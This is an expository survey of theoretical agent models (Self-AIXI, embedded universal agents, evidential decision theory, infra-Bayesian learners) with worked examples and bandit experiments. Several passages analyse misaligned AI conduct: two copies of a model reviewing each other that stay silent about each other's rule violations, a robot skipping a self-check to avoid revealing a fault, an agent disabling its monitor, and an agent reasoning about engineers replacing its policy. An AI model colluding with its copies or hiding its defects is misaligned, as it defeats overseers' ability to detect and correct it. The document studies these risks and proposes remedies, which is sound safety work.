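AIXI and reflective AIXI plan on the assumption that they will choose the best action at every later step. They have no beliefs about what they will actually do. In 2023 Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy. It has the usual mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture, $\zeta$, over policies that it might be running. Percepts change the weights in the first mixture, and the agent's own actions change the weights in the second. At each step it picks

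$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a}\; Q_{\xi^\zeta}(h_{<t}, a),$$

where $Q_{\xi^\zeta}(h_{<t},a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts.

This agent searches only one step ahead, but it can come to act as if it searched further. Each choice improves on what $\zeta$ predicted and then enters the history, so $\zeta$ learns to predict improved choices. A one-step improvement on a policy that already looks one step ahead amounts to looking two steps ahead, and so on.

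This requires $\zeta$ to give positive weight to the policy that Self-AIXI actually follows, which is the grain of truth problem applied to a single agent. Meulemans and colleagues point out that Catt and colleagues did not prove that it does. Wyeth and colleagues filled this gap with a reflective oracle, which places the agent in its own class of policies, much as reflective AIXI belongs to its own hypothesis class.

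The agent can still choose badly even if its beliefs about what it usually does are correct. Suppose that in each round it can take a reward of 0.6 immediately or pull a lever. If it pulls the lever, it then chooses left for a reward of 1 or right for no reward. If $\zeta$ assigns left a probability of 0.5, the agent values pulling the lever at 0.5 and takes the 0.6 instead. It would choose left after pulling the lever, but it may never learn this because it never pulls the lever.

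Meulemans and colleagues disprove a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that a condition excluding such traps holds for all reasonable hypothesis classes. With some choices of universal computer for the simplicity prior, there is a computable environment in which an agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead never approaches the policy that is best by its own beliefs.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) repairs Self-AIXI by making it take a random action with a small probability $\tau$ at every step, and argues that the result is nearly optimal in the long run. This has the same danger as Thompson sampling, and the random actions never stop. If $\tau$ is 0.01 and one of a robot's two actions drops an anvil on its own chip, the robot has a better than even chance of dropping it within 139 steps. Meulemans and colleagues avoid random actions by letting the agent look further ahead as time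 passes.

### From environments to universes

Self-AIXI models itself separately from the world, so when it learns that it tends to cooperate, it doesn't change its prediction of how a copy of it will behave. In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues published a framework that merges the two models into a single mixture over hypotheses called *universes*. A universe $\lambda$ is a probability distribution over whole histories, so it predicts both the agent's actions, $\lambda(a_t \mid h_{<t})$, and its percepts, $\lambda(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)$. The percepts may come from other agents that are predicting this one.

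The mixture over universes, $\rho$, updates on both actions and percepts, by the same rule as joint AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues require $\rho$ to give every finite history a positive probability, which prevents the division by zero that can occur in evidential decision theory. Including a single universe in the mixture where everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement.

An *embedded Bayes-optimal agent* ignores the mixture's forecast of its own actions and follows the policy that would get the most reward if the percepts came from $\rho(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)$. A *one-step planner* uses the forecast for everything after its next action, as Self-AIXI does.

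Meulemans and colleagues call an agent's beliefs *coupled* if its policy carries information about its environment. For a universe made up of policy $\pi$ and environment $\nu$, they measure the degree of functional similarity by

$$S = \log_2 \frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)},$$

where $w$ is the prior weight. (The base of the logarithm is a matter of convention, and base 2 gives an answer in bits.)

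Suppose an agent and its opponent each either always cooperate or always defect. The agent considers both policies equally likely and assigns probability 1/2 to the opponent being its copy. A universe in which both cooperate then has prior weight 3/8. Separate beliefs about the two players would give it 1/4, so $S$ is about 0.58 bits. A universe in which the agent cooperates and the opponent defects has weight 1/8, and its $S$ is −1 bit.

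These numbers also affect how fast the agent can learn. Its total prediction loss is at most the negative logarithm of the true universe's prior weight. If both players cooperate, this bound is about 1.4 bits with coupled beliefs and 2 bits with separate ones. If their actions differ, it is 3 bits with coupled beliefs and still 2 with separate ones. The coupled predictor never does worse on average when universes are weighted by the coupled prior. If $S$ is zero for every universe, an embedded agent behaves exactly like a dualistic one.

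### Why simple universes contain copies

Agents can resemble each other because they share an origin, as two AI systems built on the same base model do, or because they have found the same solution to a similar problem. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent with a simplicity prior will take such resemblances into account without being instructed to.

Suppose the shortest program for an agent takes 1,000 bits. Describing a universe with two copies of the agent takes only slightly more, since the description can include the program once and an instruction to use it twice. Describing a universe that pairs the agent with an unrelated one of equal complexity takes about 2,000 bits, so its prior weight is roughly $2^{-1000}$ times that of the first universe. In general, $S$ is approximately the sum of the lengths of the shortest separate descriptions of the policy and the environment, minus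 the length of their shortest joint description, up to a constant. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the simplicity prior is coupled for any universal computer and encoding, and that some pairs of policy and environment have an arbitrarily high degree of similarity.

The theorem doesn't determine what probability an agent should assign to meeting its copy. There is only one copy, but there can be up to $2^{1000}$ different programs of 1,000 bits, and their tiny weights may add up to as much as the copy's. Meulemans and colleagues say that a simplicity prior would motivate a high probability for the copy, but they compare a single universe that contains a copy with a single universe that doesn't.

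### The twin prisoner's dilemma

This probability matters a great deal when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its twin. The payoffs are again 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when one player defects alone. Let $\beta$ be the probability the agent gives to its opponent being a copy, and let $c$ be the probability that an opponent who is not a copy cooperates. An embedded agent that cares only about the current round values its two actions at

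$$\text{cooperate: } 2\beta + 2(1-\beta)c, \qquad \text{defect: } \beta + (1-\beta)(1 + 2c).$$

The first minus the second is $2\beta - 1$, so the agent cooperates if it thinks the opponent is more likely than not to be a copy, whatever the value of $c$. A dualistic agent that treats the opponent's current move as independent of its own still expects to gain 1 by defecting, so it always defects.

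Meulemans and colleagues work through a repeated version in which neither twin knows at first that the other is a copy. For example, suppose each twin starts with $\beta = 0.2$. Each twin also considers the possibility that its opponent is unrelated, and assigns a probability of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 2^{-k}$ to such an opponent defecting in all of the first $k$ rounds if the twin does too. Both twins run the same program, so they always make the same move, and each matching move is evidence that they are copies.

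| Round | Probability of a copy | Embedded agent's gain from cooperating | Dualistic agent's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.31 | −0.38 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.43 | −0.13 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.54 | +0.08 | −1 |

The embedded twins defect for three rounds and then cooperate forever, earning 2 per round, while the dualistic twins go on earning 1. If the embedded twins had started with $\beta = 0.05$, they would have defected forever. Even endless matching moves would have raised $\beta$ only to about 0.34, because an unrelated opponent might also always defect. With these numbers, $\beta$ has to start above about 0.09 for cooperation to begin.

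A dualistic agent can reach the same result through a false belief. Suppose it has no fixed knowledge of the game's structure and gives a prior weight of 0.2 to an environment that echoes its move back. The evidence for this environment grows just as the evidence for a copy did, and the agent starts to cooperate in the same round as the embedded agent. It wrongly believes that its cooperation causes the opponent's, but nothing it observes contradicts this. Meulemans and colleagues accept that the two kinds of agent can behave identically here. They argue that a simplicity prior gives the embedded agent a reason to expect copies, while the echo is an ad hoc hypothesis.

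### Two kinds of embedded equilibrium

Since mutual cooperation is never a Nash equilibrium of this game, Meulemans and colleagues define new types of equilibrium that include it. In an *$\varepsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent follows the policy that is the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, counting its actions as evidence. The probability each agent assigns to any event must also be within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability.

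In the exact version, with $\varepsilon = 0$, twins that are certain to cooperate give defection a probability of zero, so their beliefs don't determine what would follow it. Meulemans and colleagues define those beliefs by a limit in which the agent gives mutual cooperation a probability of $1-\delta$ and mutual defection a probability of $\delta$, and $\delta$ shrinks to zero. For every positive $\delta$, the agent believes that if it defected, its twin would too. It keeps this belief in the limit, so cooperation remains its best response. If the agent had instead assigned probability $\delta$ to defecting alone, it would have concluded that defection has a payoff of 3. Both sets of beliefs are fully consistent with a history of unbroken cooperation.

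An *embedded equilibrium* removes this freedom. All agents know one another's policies and share a probability distribution $q$ over possible universes, supplied by nature or a designer. They use $q$ to work out what would follow from actions that nobody takes. If $q$ makes it almost certain that both players run the same program, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium of a repeated game is an embedded equilibrium for a suitable $q$, and every embedded equilibrium is a subjective equilibrium, but neither converse holds.

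The main convergence theorem applies to repeated games in which all players see every move and know their own payoffs. Each agent's mixture must give every history positive probability and have a grain of truth, which here means it includes the universe made up of the real environment and the agent's own policy. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a time after which, with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the agents play an $\varepsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium. If they all have the same mixture, their play also comes close to an embedded equilibrium.

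When the agents do not know the game and cannot see everything, the theorem still holds for a version of the equilibrium in which their private histories may be correlated. But Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this setting, for any environment and any deterministic policies, some set of beliefs makes those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. The agents only have to believe that every action they never take would lead to disaster. For example, an agent can be in equilibrium whether it disables its monitor every night or never touches it. Convergence to this kind of equilibrium therefore does not rule out any deterministic behaviour unless something is known about the agents' priors.

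### Putting the agent in its own hypothesis class

Meulemans and colleagues call their full theory MUPI, for embedded universal predictive intelligence. It supplies the grain of truth in two ways. One way is to extend the reflective oracles of earlier work from environments to universes. These are the universes that programs with access to the oracle can generate, and they include universes that combine embedded agents with a computable environment.

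The other uses a new device, the *reflective universal inductor*. Unlike a reflective oracle, which answers questions about any program, this device answers questions only about the mixture $\rho$, such as whether $\rho$ assigns a probability above 0.7 to the next bit of a history being 1. The mixture averages over programs that may consult the same device, so the definition is circular. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent solution exists, though it may not be the only one.

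Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor does not fill in the missing probability when a program stops producing output. Meulemans and colleagues suggest reading that probability as the chance that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. But all agents must share one prior, and a program has to fix how many questions it will ask before it asks any. This makes exact planning over an infinite future impossible, so the agents plan over a finite number of steps with a small error. They converge if the number of steps grows without limit and the error shrinks to zero.

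### Planning for a damaged chip

An agent that predicts its own actions could, in principle, foresee that damage will make it choose badly. Neither AIXI nor joint AIXI takes this into account when planning. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.5 per step. If an anvil falls on its chip, it could get 0.6 per step by choosing well, but the damaged chip will choose at random and get 0.2. Suppose the robot's leading hypothesis predicts all this correctly. The embedded Bayes-optimal agent ignores the forecast of its own actions, so it expects 0.6 and drops the anvil. The one-step planner uses the forecast, so it expects about 0.2 and leaves the anvil alone. The one-step planner could reason the same way about engineers who plan to replace its policy.

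Unfortunately, the change that ensures convergence works against this. An agent that plans 1,000 steps ahead assumes that it will choose well for all 1,000 and uses its self-model only for later steps. As its planning horizon grows, it becomes more like the agent that drops the anvil.

The convergence theorems do not cover the damaged robot either. In these theorems, the true universe combines an environment with the policy that the agent's planning method produces, and that policy stays in control throughout. The agent can consider hypotheses in which its chip breaks, but the theorems apply only if the real chip keeps working. The embedded framework gives the agent a reason to protect its own decision-making but does not prove that the agent will do so.

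### Objections to evidential reasoning

A causal decision theorist would object that the twin's move does not depend on the agent's, so the agent gives up a reward of 1 for nothing. Meulemans and colleagues agree that there is no causal link. In each universe in their repeated games, the players choose independently given the history, and their moves are correlated only because the agent is uncertain which universe it is in. But they argue that classical game theory also makes an assumption, which is that the other players' policies stay fixed while one player considers a change. That assumption can be inaccurate if the players run similar programs. They also cite cases constructed by the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which causal reasoners, unlike evidential reasoners, make plans that they later abandon.

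Their two stated reasons for choosing the evidential rule are more practical. It makes possible some ways to cooperate that causal reasoning rules out, and it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent the effect of an intervention. Neither reason shows that the rule leads to good decisions when an action is a sign of something bad that the agent cannot change.

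For example, a robot may have a fault that would make it lose 10 points. Running a self-check loses no points and would reduce the loss from a fault to 8. The robot gives equal weight to a universe in which it is faulty and one in which it is healthy, and believes that faulty robots check themselves 90 per cent of the time and healthy ones 10 per cent. If it considers checking, its probability of a fault rises to 0.9 and it expects to lose 7.2 points. If it considers not checking, the probability falls to 0.1 and it expects to lose 1 point. It therefore skips the check. A dualistic robot keeps the probability at one half whichever action it considers. It expects to lose 4 points if it checks and 5 if it doesn't, so it runs the check.

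The embedded robot doesn't check because of what it believes a check would reveal, and if it never checks, it never tests that belief directly. Learning might still correct the belief, since the robot's predictions about what actually happens eventually become accurate. But the lack of a direct test is a serious weakness for people who want AI systems to report their own defects.

The evidential rule also does not help the applicant for the security guard job. Once the applicant has the job, stealing is no longer evidence that the interviewer will reject them, so an evidential reasoner steals just as a causal one does. Rules that evaluate whole policies instead of single actions are meant to handle such cases. Meulemans and colleagues do not pursue these rules, which they consider hard to formalize for sequences of decisions and less closely related to current prediction models.

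### Foundation models, and copies that check each other

Meulemans and colleagues present their agent as an idealized version of AI agents built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots. Like $\rho$, such a model predicts the next item in a sequence, whether an observation or one of its own actions. A trained network also returns a prediction without simulating an endless chain of agents predicting one another. Since many deployed agents share the same base model, they might recognize their similarity and coordinate with very little communication. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that this could make large societies of AI agents more capable.

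The paper supports these claims with definitions, proofs and worked examples, and has no experiments section. The analogy is closer for prediction than for choice. As Meulemans and colleagues observe, developers typically use the predictive model only as a starting point and then train the agent to repeat whatever earned rewards. Such an agent may not choose actions based on what they would reveal about its copies, and experiments on actual models are needed to find out whether it does.

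If AI agents reasoned like this, the effect on safety would depend on their jobs. Two copies that negotiate for different people could avoid a damaging conflict that classical reasoners would get into. But if a developer uses one copy to check another, the same reasoning could lead the copies to hide each other's misbehavior. This is an inference from the theory, which does not prove it.

Suppose two copies review each other's work, and both have broken a rule. To encourage reporting, the developer gives an agent 3 if it reports while the other stays silent, and gives the silent one 0. Each gets 1 if both report and 2 if both stay silent. This is the prisoner's dilemma, with silence in place of cooperation. With the beliefs in the table above, the copies would report each other for three rounds and stay silent from the fourth, although reporting earns each of them more whatever the other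 does. A developer who expected both to keep reporting for that reason would not discover the mistake in a three-round test.

The example also suggests a remedy. If mutual reporting gave each agent 2.5 instead of 1, reporting would be best for both causal and evidential reasoners, because matching copies would do better by both reporting than by both staying silent. This works only if the developer controls everything the agents value, including any gain from an undiscovered violation. Using a different model as the checker might also help by making the two less likely to match, but agents with different origins can still arrive at the same strategy.

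## Infra-Bayesian agents, which learn without a true hypothesis

The convergence theorems for embedded agents require each agent's mixture to contain the true universe, and Meulemans and colleagues rely on idealized devices such as reflective oracles to meet it. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism, a theory meant to weaken this requirement. An infra-Bayesian agent learns from hypotheses that each describe only some features of the world, and it plans for the worst case consistent with those hypotheses.

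### Hypotheses that leave things open

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Kosoy explained why an agent cannot hold a complete description of a world that contains it. Like AIXI, the agent needs more computing power than any of its hypotheses, so none of them can describe it completely. The agent also runs into self-reference, like the two programs playing matching pennies, because it could do the opposite of whatever it predicted. Kosoy called reflective oracles a "very fragile" way around this because the agents have to agree on one in advance.

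The rest of the world is also an obstacle to having a true hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that the physical world involves far more computation than an agent inside it can perform. Any set of hypotheses that included an exact description of physics would be too large to use.

A Bayesian agent can consider only hypotheses that it can compute, and each assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. The agent is therefore certain from the start that the world is simple enough for it to compute. Kosoy called this a dogmatic belief. No observation can correct it, because it holds under every hypothesis the agent considers.

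A partial hypothesis avoids this commitment. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and one hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is zero. This hypothesis gives no probabilities for the odd-numbered bits, which may follow a pattern that no computer could produce. A Bayesian agent cannot express the hypothesis by averaging over all the sequences that fit it, because the average is still a single distribution with definite probabilities for the odd bits. An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many partial hypotheses, and if one of them is true, the agent can learn this and exploit it.

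An infra-Bayesian agent can do better against the machine that alternates strictly between heads and tails, where the Bayesian agent with two hypotheses about biased coins guessed wrong in every round. Suppose the infra-Bayesian agent has learned that every even-numbered toss lands tails, but knows nothing about the others. It guesses tails in the even rounds and is right every time. In the odd rounds it can toss its own coin, which makes it right half the time on average whatever the machine does, as long as the machine cannot predict the agent's toss. The agent earns 0.75 a round on average, compared with 0 for the Bayesian agent and 1 for someone who knew the whole pattern.

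### Credal sets and lower expectations

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty to which an agent assigns no probabilities. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), illustrates it with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn and win \$100 if they are right. They usually have no preference between red and black, but value either bet on the second urn less than either bet on the first. No single probability of red can explain this, because a Bayesian's values for the two bets on one urn must add up to \$100.

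A *credal set* can explain it. This is a set of probability distributions that is closed, so that it includes its own boundary, and convex, so that it includes every average of its members. Adding the averages makes no difference to decisions, because an average is never worse than the worst of its parts. The *lower expectation* of a quantity $f$ is its expected value under the least favourable distribution in the credal set $\Psi$:

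$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f].$$

If the probability of red in the second urn can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the lower expectation of a bet on either colour is \$40, compared with \$50 for the first urn.

An infra-Bayesian agent follows the maximin rule, picking the policy with the highest lower expectation. If it has several partial hypotheses $\Psi_i$ with prior weights $w_i$, it takes the worst case within each and averages the results using those weights, so a policy's value is $\sum_i w_i\,\underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\Psi_i}[f]$. Kosoy notes that the mathematics is the same as for a game against an opponent who wants the agent to do badly. Here, though, the opponent only represents caution. As in such games, randomizing can help. In an odd round at the alternating machine, any fixed guess has a worst case of 0, while a coin toss has a worst case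 of 1/2.

### Updating without forgetting what might have happened

The obvious way to update a credal set, applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in it, can make the agent abandon a plan that was best at the start, even when nothing unexpected has happened.

Suppose an urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent gets a reward of 1. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or black and gets 1 if the bet is correct.

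Before the draw, the better plan is to bet on black. The agent then wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has probability 2/3 whatever the mix. If it plans to bet on red, it wins if the ball is red or yellow, a probability that falls to 1/3 if the urn has no yellow balls.

Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow and applies Bayes' rule to every possible mix. The probability of red is between 1/3 and 1, and that of black is between 0 and 2/3. Red now has the higher worst-case probability, so the agent switches its bet to red. But at the start, the lower expectation of its new policy was 1/3, half that of the policy it gave up.

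Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by recording what the ruled-out branch was worth. It replaces each probability distribution with a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ is a distribution, $\lambda$ is a scale factor and $b$ is an offset. The pair gives $f$ the value $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, a workshop paper from May 2026 by Manish Aryal and fourteen co-authors, writes the update as

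$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\mu((1-L)\,g)\big).$$

Here $L$ is 1 on the histories that fit the observation and 0 on the rest, and $g$ is the total reward of each history. The first part of the new pair drops the histories that do not fit, without scaling up the others. The second part is the old offset plus the reward expected from the dropped histories.

In the urn example it is enough to follow the two extreme mixes. "Not yellow" removes the yellow branch, and its expected reward becomes the offset:

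| Black balls in the urn | Weight left on red | Weight left on black | Offset | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The worst case is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, as before the draw, so the agent keeps to its plan. The full rule also rescales the pairs so that constant rewards of 0 and 1 have lower expectations of 0 and 1, respectively, but both conditions already hold here.

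With a single distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect the choice and Bayesians can ignore it. When there are several distributions, an agent's beliefs after an observation depend on what it stood to gain in the branch that didn't happen. If yellow paid nothing, both offsets would be 0, and the agent would bet on red before and after the announcement.

### Regret against a guaranteed reward

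Kosoy's thesis proves that agents can learn partial hypotheses in bandit problems, the simplest kind of repeated choice. In each round the agent picks one of several options, called arms, and sees an outcome that determines its reward. Each arm usually has a fixed distribution of rewards, but in Kosoy's version it has a fixed credal set. The outcome in each round may follow any distribution in that set, and the distribution can depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent does not know the credal sets, but one of its hypotheses about them is correct.

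In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent sets the timing of a city's traffic lights each day. The residents of one neighbourhood make a constant average number of leisure trips. Whether they drive to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. The agent has to learn this average, and its uncertainty about the destinations is Knightian.

If $H(x)$ is the credal set of arm $x$, regret over $N$ rounds is

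$$N \cdot \max_x \min_{\zeta \in H(x)} \mathbb{E}_\zeta[r] \;-\; \min_\nu \mathbb{E}_\nu\left[r_1 + \dots + r_N\right],$$

where $\nu$ ranges over all the ways of choosing outcomes from the credal sets. The first term is the reward that someone could guarantee who knew the credal sets but not what would happen within them. At the alternating machine, with the hypothesis about even tosses, this benchmark is 0.75 a round and not 1. A stricter benchmark would often be out of reach. Appel and Kosoy cite a proof that in some problems of this kind, regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

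Kosoy's bound rests on four assumptions:

- Each hypothesis restricts only the average outcome of an arm.
- The restrictions are linear equations, such as a fixed average for the total number of trips, and not inequalities.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and changes at a limited rate.
- The hypotheses differ only in a finite number of parameters, on which the equations depend linearly.

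Her algorithm keeps a set of the hypotheses that still fit the data. It picks the one that promises the highest guaranteed reward and plays the best arm for it until the outcomes are informative enough to shrink the set. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is at most of the order of

$$\frac{R}{S}\, D_Z^2\, D_W^{5/6}\, \sqrt{N} + D_Z^2\, C.$$

$D_Z$ is the dimension of the parameter space, $D_W$ is the number of independent equations and $C$ is the range of the rewards. $R$ is large if the equations are badly scaled, and $S$ is small if a credal set barely grazes the edge of the space of possible outcomes. Average regret per round falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so playing a hundred times as many rounds reduces it to about a tenth. If the arm that a wrong hypothesis recommends always produces outcomes clearly at odds with that hypothesis, total regret grows only with the logarithm of $N$.

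Excluding inequalities is a serious restriction because many safety requirements are inequalities, such as a cap on the probability of an accident. Kosoy shows that the restriction can't simply be dropped. For one family of inequalities about outcomes in $D$ dimensions, regret grows at least as fast as $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, which is $N^{0.9}$ when $D$ is 21.

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to any class of models that give each action a credal set. An action can be a whole policy for an episode, so their framework includes reinforcement learning in which every episode starts afresh. Their agent predicts using a kind of betting market. Each model has a bettor that tends to profit if the model is true and the market's odds conflict with it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A bettor that kept profiting would eventually have more than the total wealth,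 so the odds cannot conflict with a true model for long. With $|\mathcal{H}|$ models, the total error is at most $\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)$ with probability $1-\delta$, which is close to the corresponding bound for Bayesian updating.

Another bettor always bets that rewards will be lower than the market predicts. Suppose a true model implies that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market predicts 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the model but could still mislead the agent. The pessimistic bettor profits until the market's prediction falls.

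The agent then chooses actions that either earn a good reward or help it tell the models apart. Its regret over $T$ rounds is at most

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T},$$

where $\beta$ limits the market's total error and $\alpha$ its total over-optimism. The decision-estimation coefficient, $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$, measures how much reward per round the agent may have to give up because some models fit its predictions to within about $\varepsilon$. If the coefficient shrinks fast enough as $\varepsilon$ does, and good predictions are possible, the agent's average regret tends to zero.

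Both works still assume that some hypothesis in the class is true, but a partial hypothesis is much easier to get right. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but it guarantees almost nothing. The more a true hypothesis rules out, the more reward it can guarantee. If several are true, an agent with low regret gets about as much reward as the highest of their guarantees, or more. A designer can therefore include detailed hypotheses alongside vague ones without making the guarantee depend on the detailed ones being true.

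Neither work limits the computing time the agent needs, although the theory was meant to describe agents with limited computing power. Kosoy's thesis leaves computational complexity to later research, and Appel and Kosoy say their reinforcement learning algorithm is not efficient.

Like the bounds for Thompson sampling, these bounds also do not protect an agent from irreversible mistakes while it learns. Kosoy's algorithm is pessimistic within each hypothesis but optimistic in choosing between them. Suppose one of a robot's remaining hypotheses guarantees a reward of 0.6 if it drops an anvil on its own chip, and no hypothesis guarantees more than 0.5 otherwise. The robot will drop the anvil to test that hypothesis. In a bandit problem, such a test lowers the reward for only a few rounds, because the same arms are available afterwards, but a robot that has crushed its chip cannot try again.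 Kosoy told Filan that guarantees in learning theory usually assume that the agent cannot do irreversible harm, and she treated irreversible mistakes as a separate problem.

### The first implementation

Aryal and his co-authors describe their program as the first proof of concept for an infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles only problems without states, in which nothing carries over from one round to the next except what the agent has learned. The program stores each set of pairs $(\lambda\mu, b)$ by its corners, as one can store a polygon. The update never creates new corners, so the list stays short. In every round, the program computes the lower expectation of each policy on a fixed list, draws an action from the best one, and updates on the result. When the researchers tested it with a single distribution and no Knightian uncertainty, its choices in four two-armed bandits exactly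 matched those of a Bayesian agent.

The next test used two arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0. The first arm gives 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Within these ranges, the probabilities may change every round in any way, including the way that is worst for the agent, so past results don't reliably predict future rewards. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4, while the first guarantees only 0.3. Its regret against the better arm is at most 0.3 a round, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. A Bayesian agent whose prior favours the first arm can have a regret of 0.5 a round, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8.

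This comparison depends on which Bayesian agents are used. Those in the test were certain of one corner of the permitted range, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the range would also have picked the second arm. They argue that the infra-Bayesian agent needs only the ranges, while a Bayesian agent must add a prior. They also list linear regret as a limitation, since the infra-Bayesian agent's loss relative to the better arm can grow by the same amount every round. By the standard in Kosoy's thesis, however, the agent has no regret here, because it always expects at least 0.4, the most any agent could guarantee.

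The trap bandit does involve learning. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a safe world that is all. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of a catastrophe that costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm pays more in the ordinary Bayesian way, but its uncertainty about whether the world is safe is Knightian. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents that either chose greedily, always taking the action with the highest expected reward, or used Thompson sampling:

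| Probability of a risky world | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
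| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. If that was the setup, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the trapped arm once, while the Bayesian with the badly wrong prior pulled it more than 60 times.

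The infra-Bayesian agent's caution is a disadvantage when most worlds are safe. The agent learns which arm gives more reward and then avoids it, typically in 99 rounds out of 100. The other arm behaves the same way in safe and unsafe worlds, so the agent never gets evidence that its caution is unnecessary. The greedy Bayesian had a catastrophe in 1.5 per cent of runs, which at a loss of 1,000 each comes to about 15 per run. The infra-Bayesian agent gave up about 39 per run to avoid this. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether 1,000 is the true loss from a catastrophe.

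The experiment is also a weak test of the theory's main claim, which concerns worlds outside the agent's hypothesis class. The Bayesian agents' class included both the safe and the risky worlds, and the misinformed agents failed because they gave the truth a weight of 1 per cent. A slightly less confident prior would have been enough, because with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull, the arm that normally gives the higher reward has the lower expected reward once the probability of a risky world exceeds 4 per cent. A Bayesian agent that gave the two kinds of world equal weight would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent.

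### Newcomb's problem and other predictors

Kosoy and Appel also wanted agents that do well when something in the environment predicts them. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. The agent may take only an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box containing \$1,000. A reliable predictor has already put \$1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, because its choice can no longer change their contents, and usually ends up with \$1,000, while an agent that takes only the opaque box usually gets the million.

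The 2026 implementation used prizes of 1 and 10. If the agent takes one box with probability $p$ and the predictor's accuracy is $\alpha$, the expected reward is

$$10\left[\,p(2\alpha - 1) + 1 - \alpha\,\right] + (1 - p).$$

The term in brackets is the probability that the opaque box is full. The reward rises with $p$ if the accuracy $\alpha$ is above 0.55 and falls if it is below. At an accuracy of 0.9, taking one box is worth 9 and taking both is worth 2. The agent chose the better policy at every accuracy tested.

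This is a limited test, because the agent was told the prizes, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depends on its policy, and so had nothing to learn. The calculation also involves no worst case. Any agent that compared whole policies using the same formula would have taken one box.

Kosoy's account of how an agent could *learn* to take one box does use the worst case. The agent plays many times and has Knightian uncertainty about what the predictor will do. One of its hypotheses is that if a prediction is ever wrong, the agent receives an infinite reward. A perfect predictor never makes a mistake, so no observation contradicts this. An infinite reward is never the worst case, so the agent plans as if every prediction will be right, and takes one box. Kosoy said she first introduced the infinite reward as an ad hoc device. She and Appel later found they could represent a wrong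 prediction by an empty credal set, which stands for an impossible event.

In a related problem, counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for \$100. On tails it pays the agent \$1 million, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth \$499,950 on average, but an agent that sees heads and forgets the other branch has no reason to pay. An infra-Bayesian agent pays because its offset still includes the value of tails.

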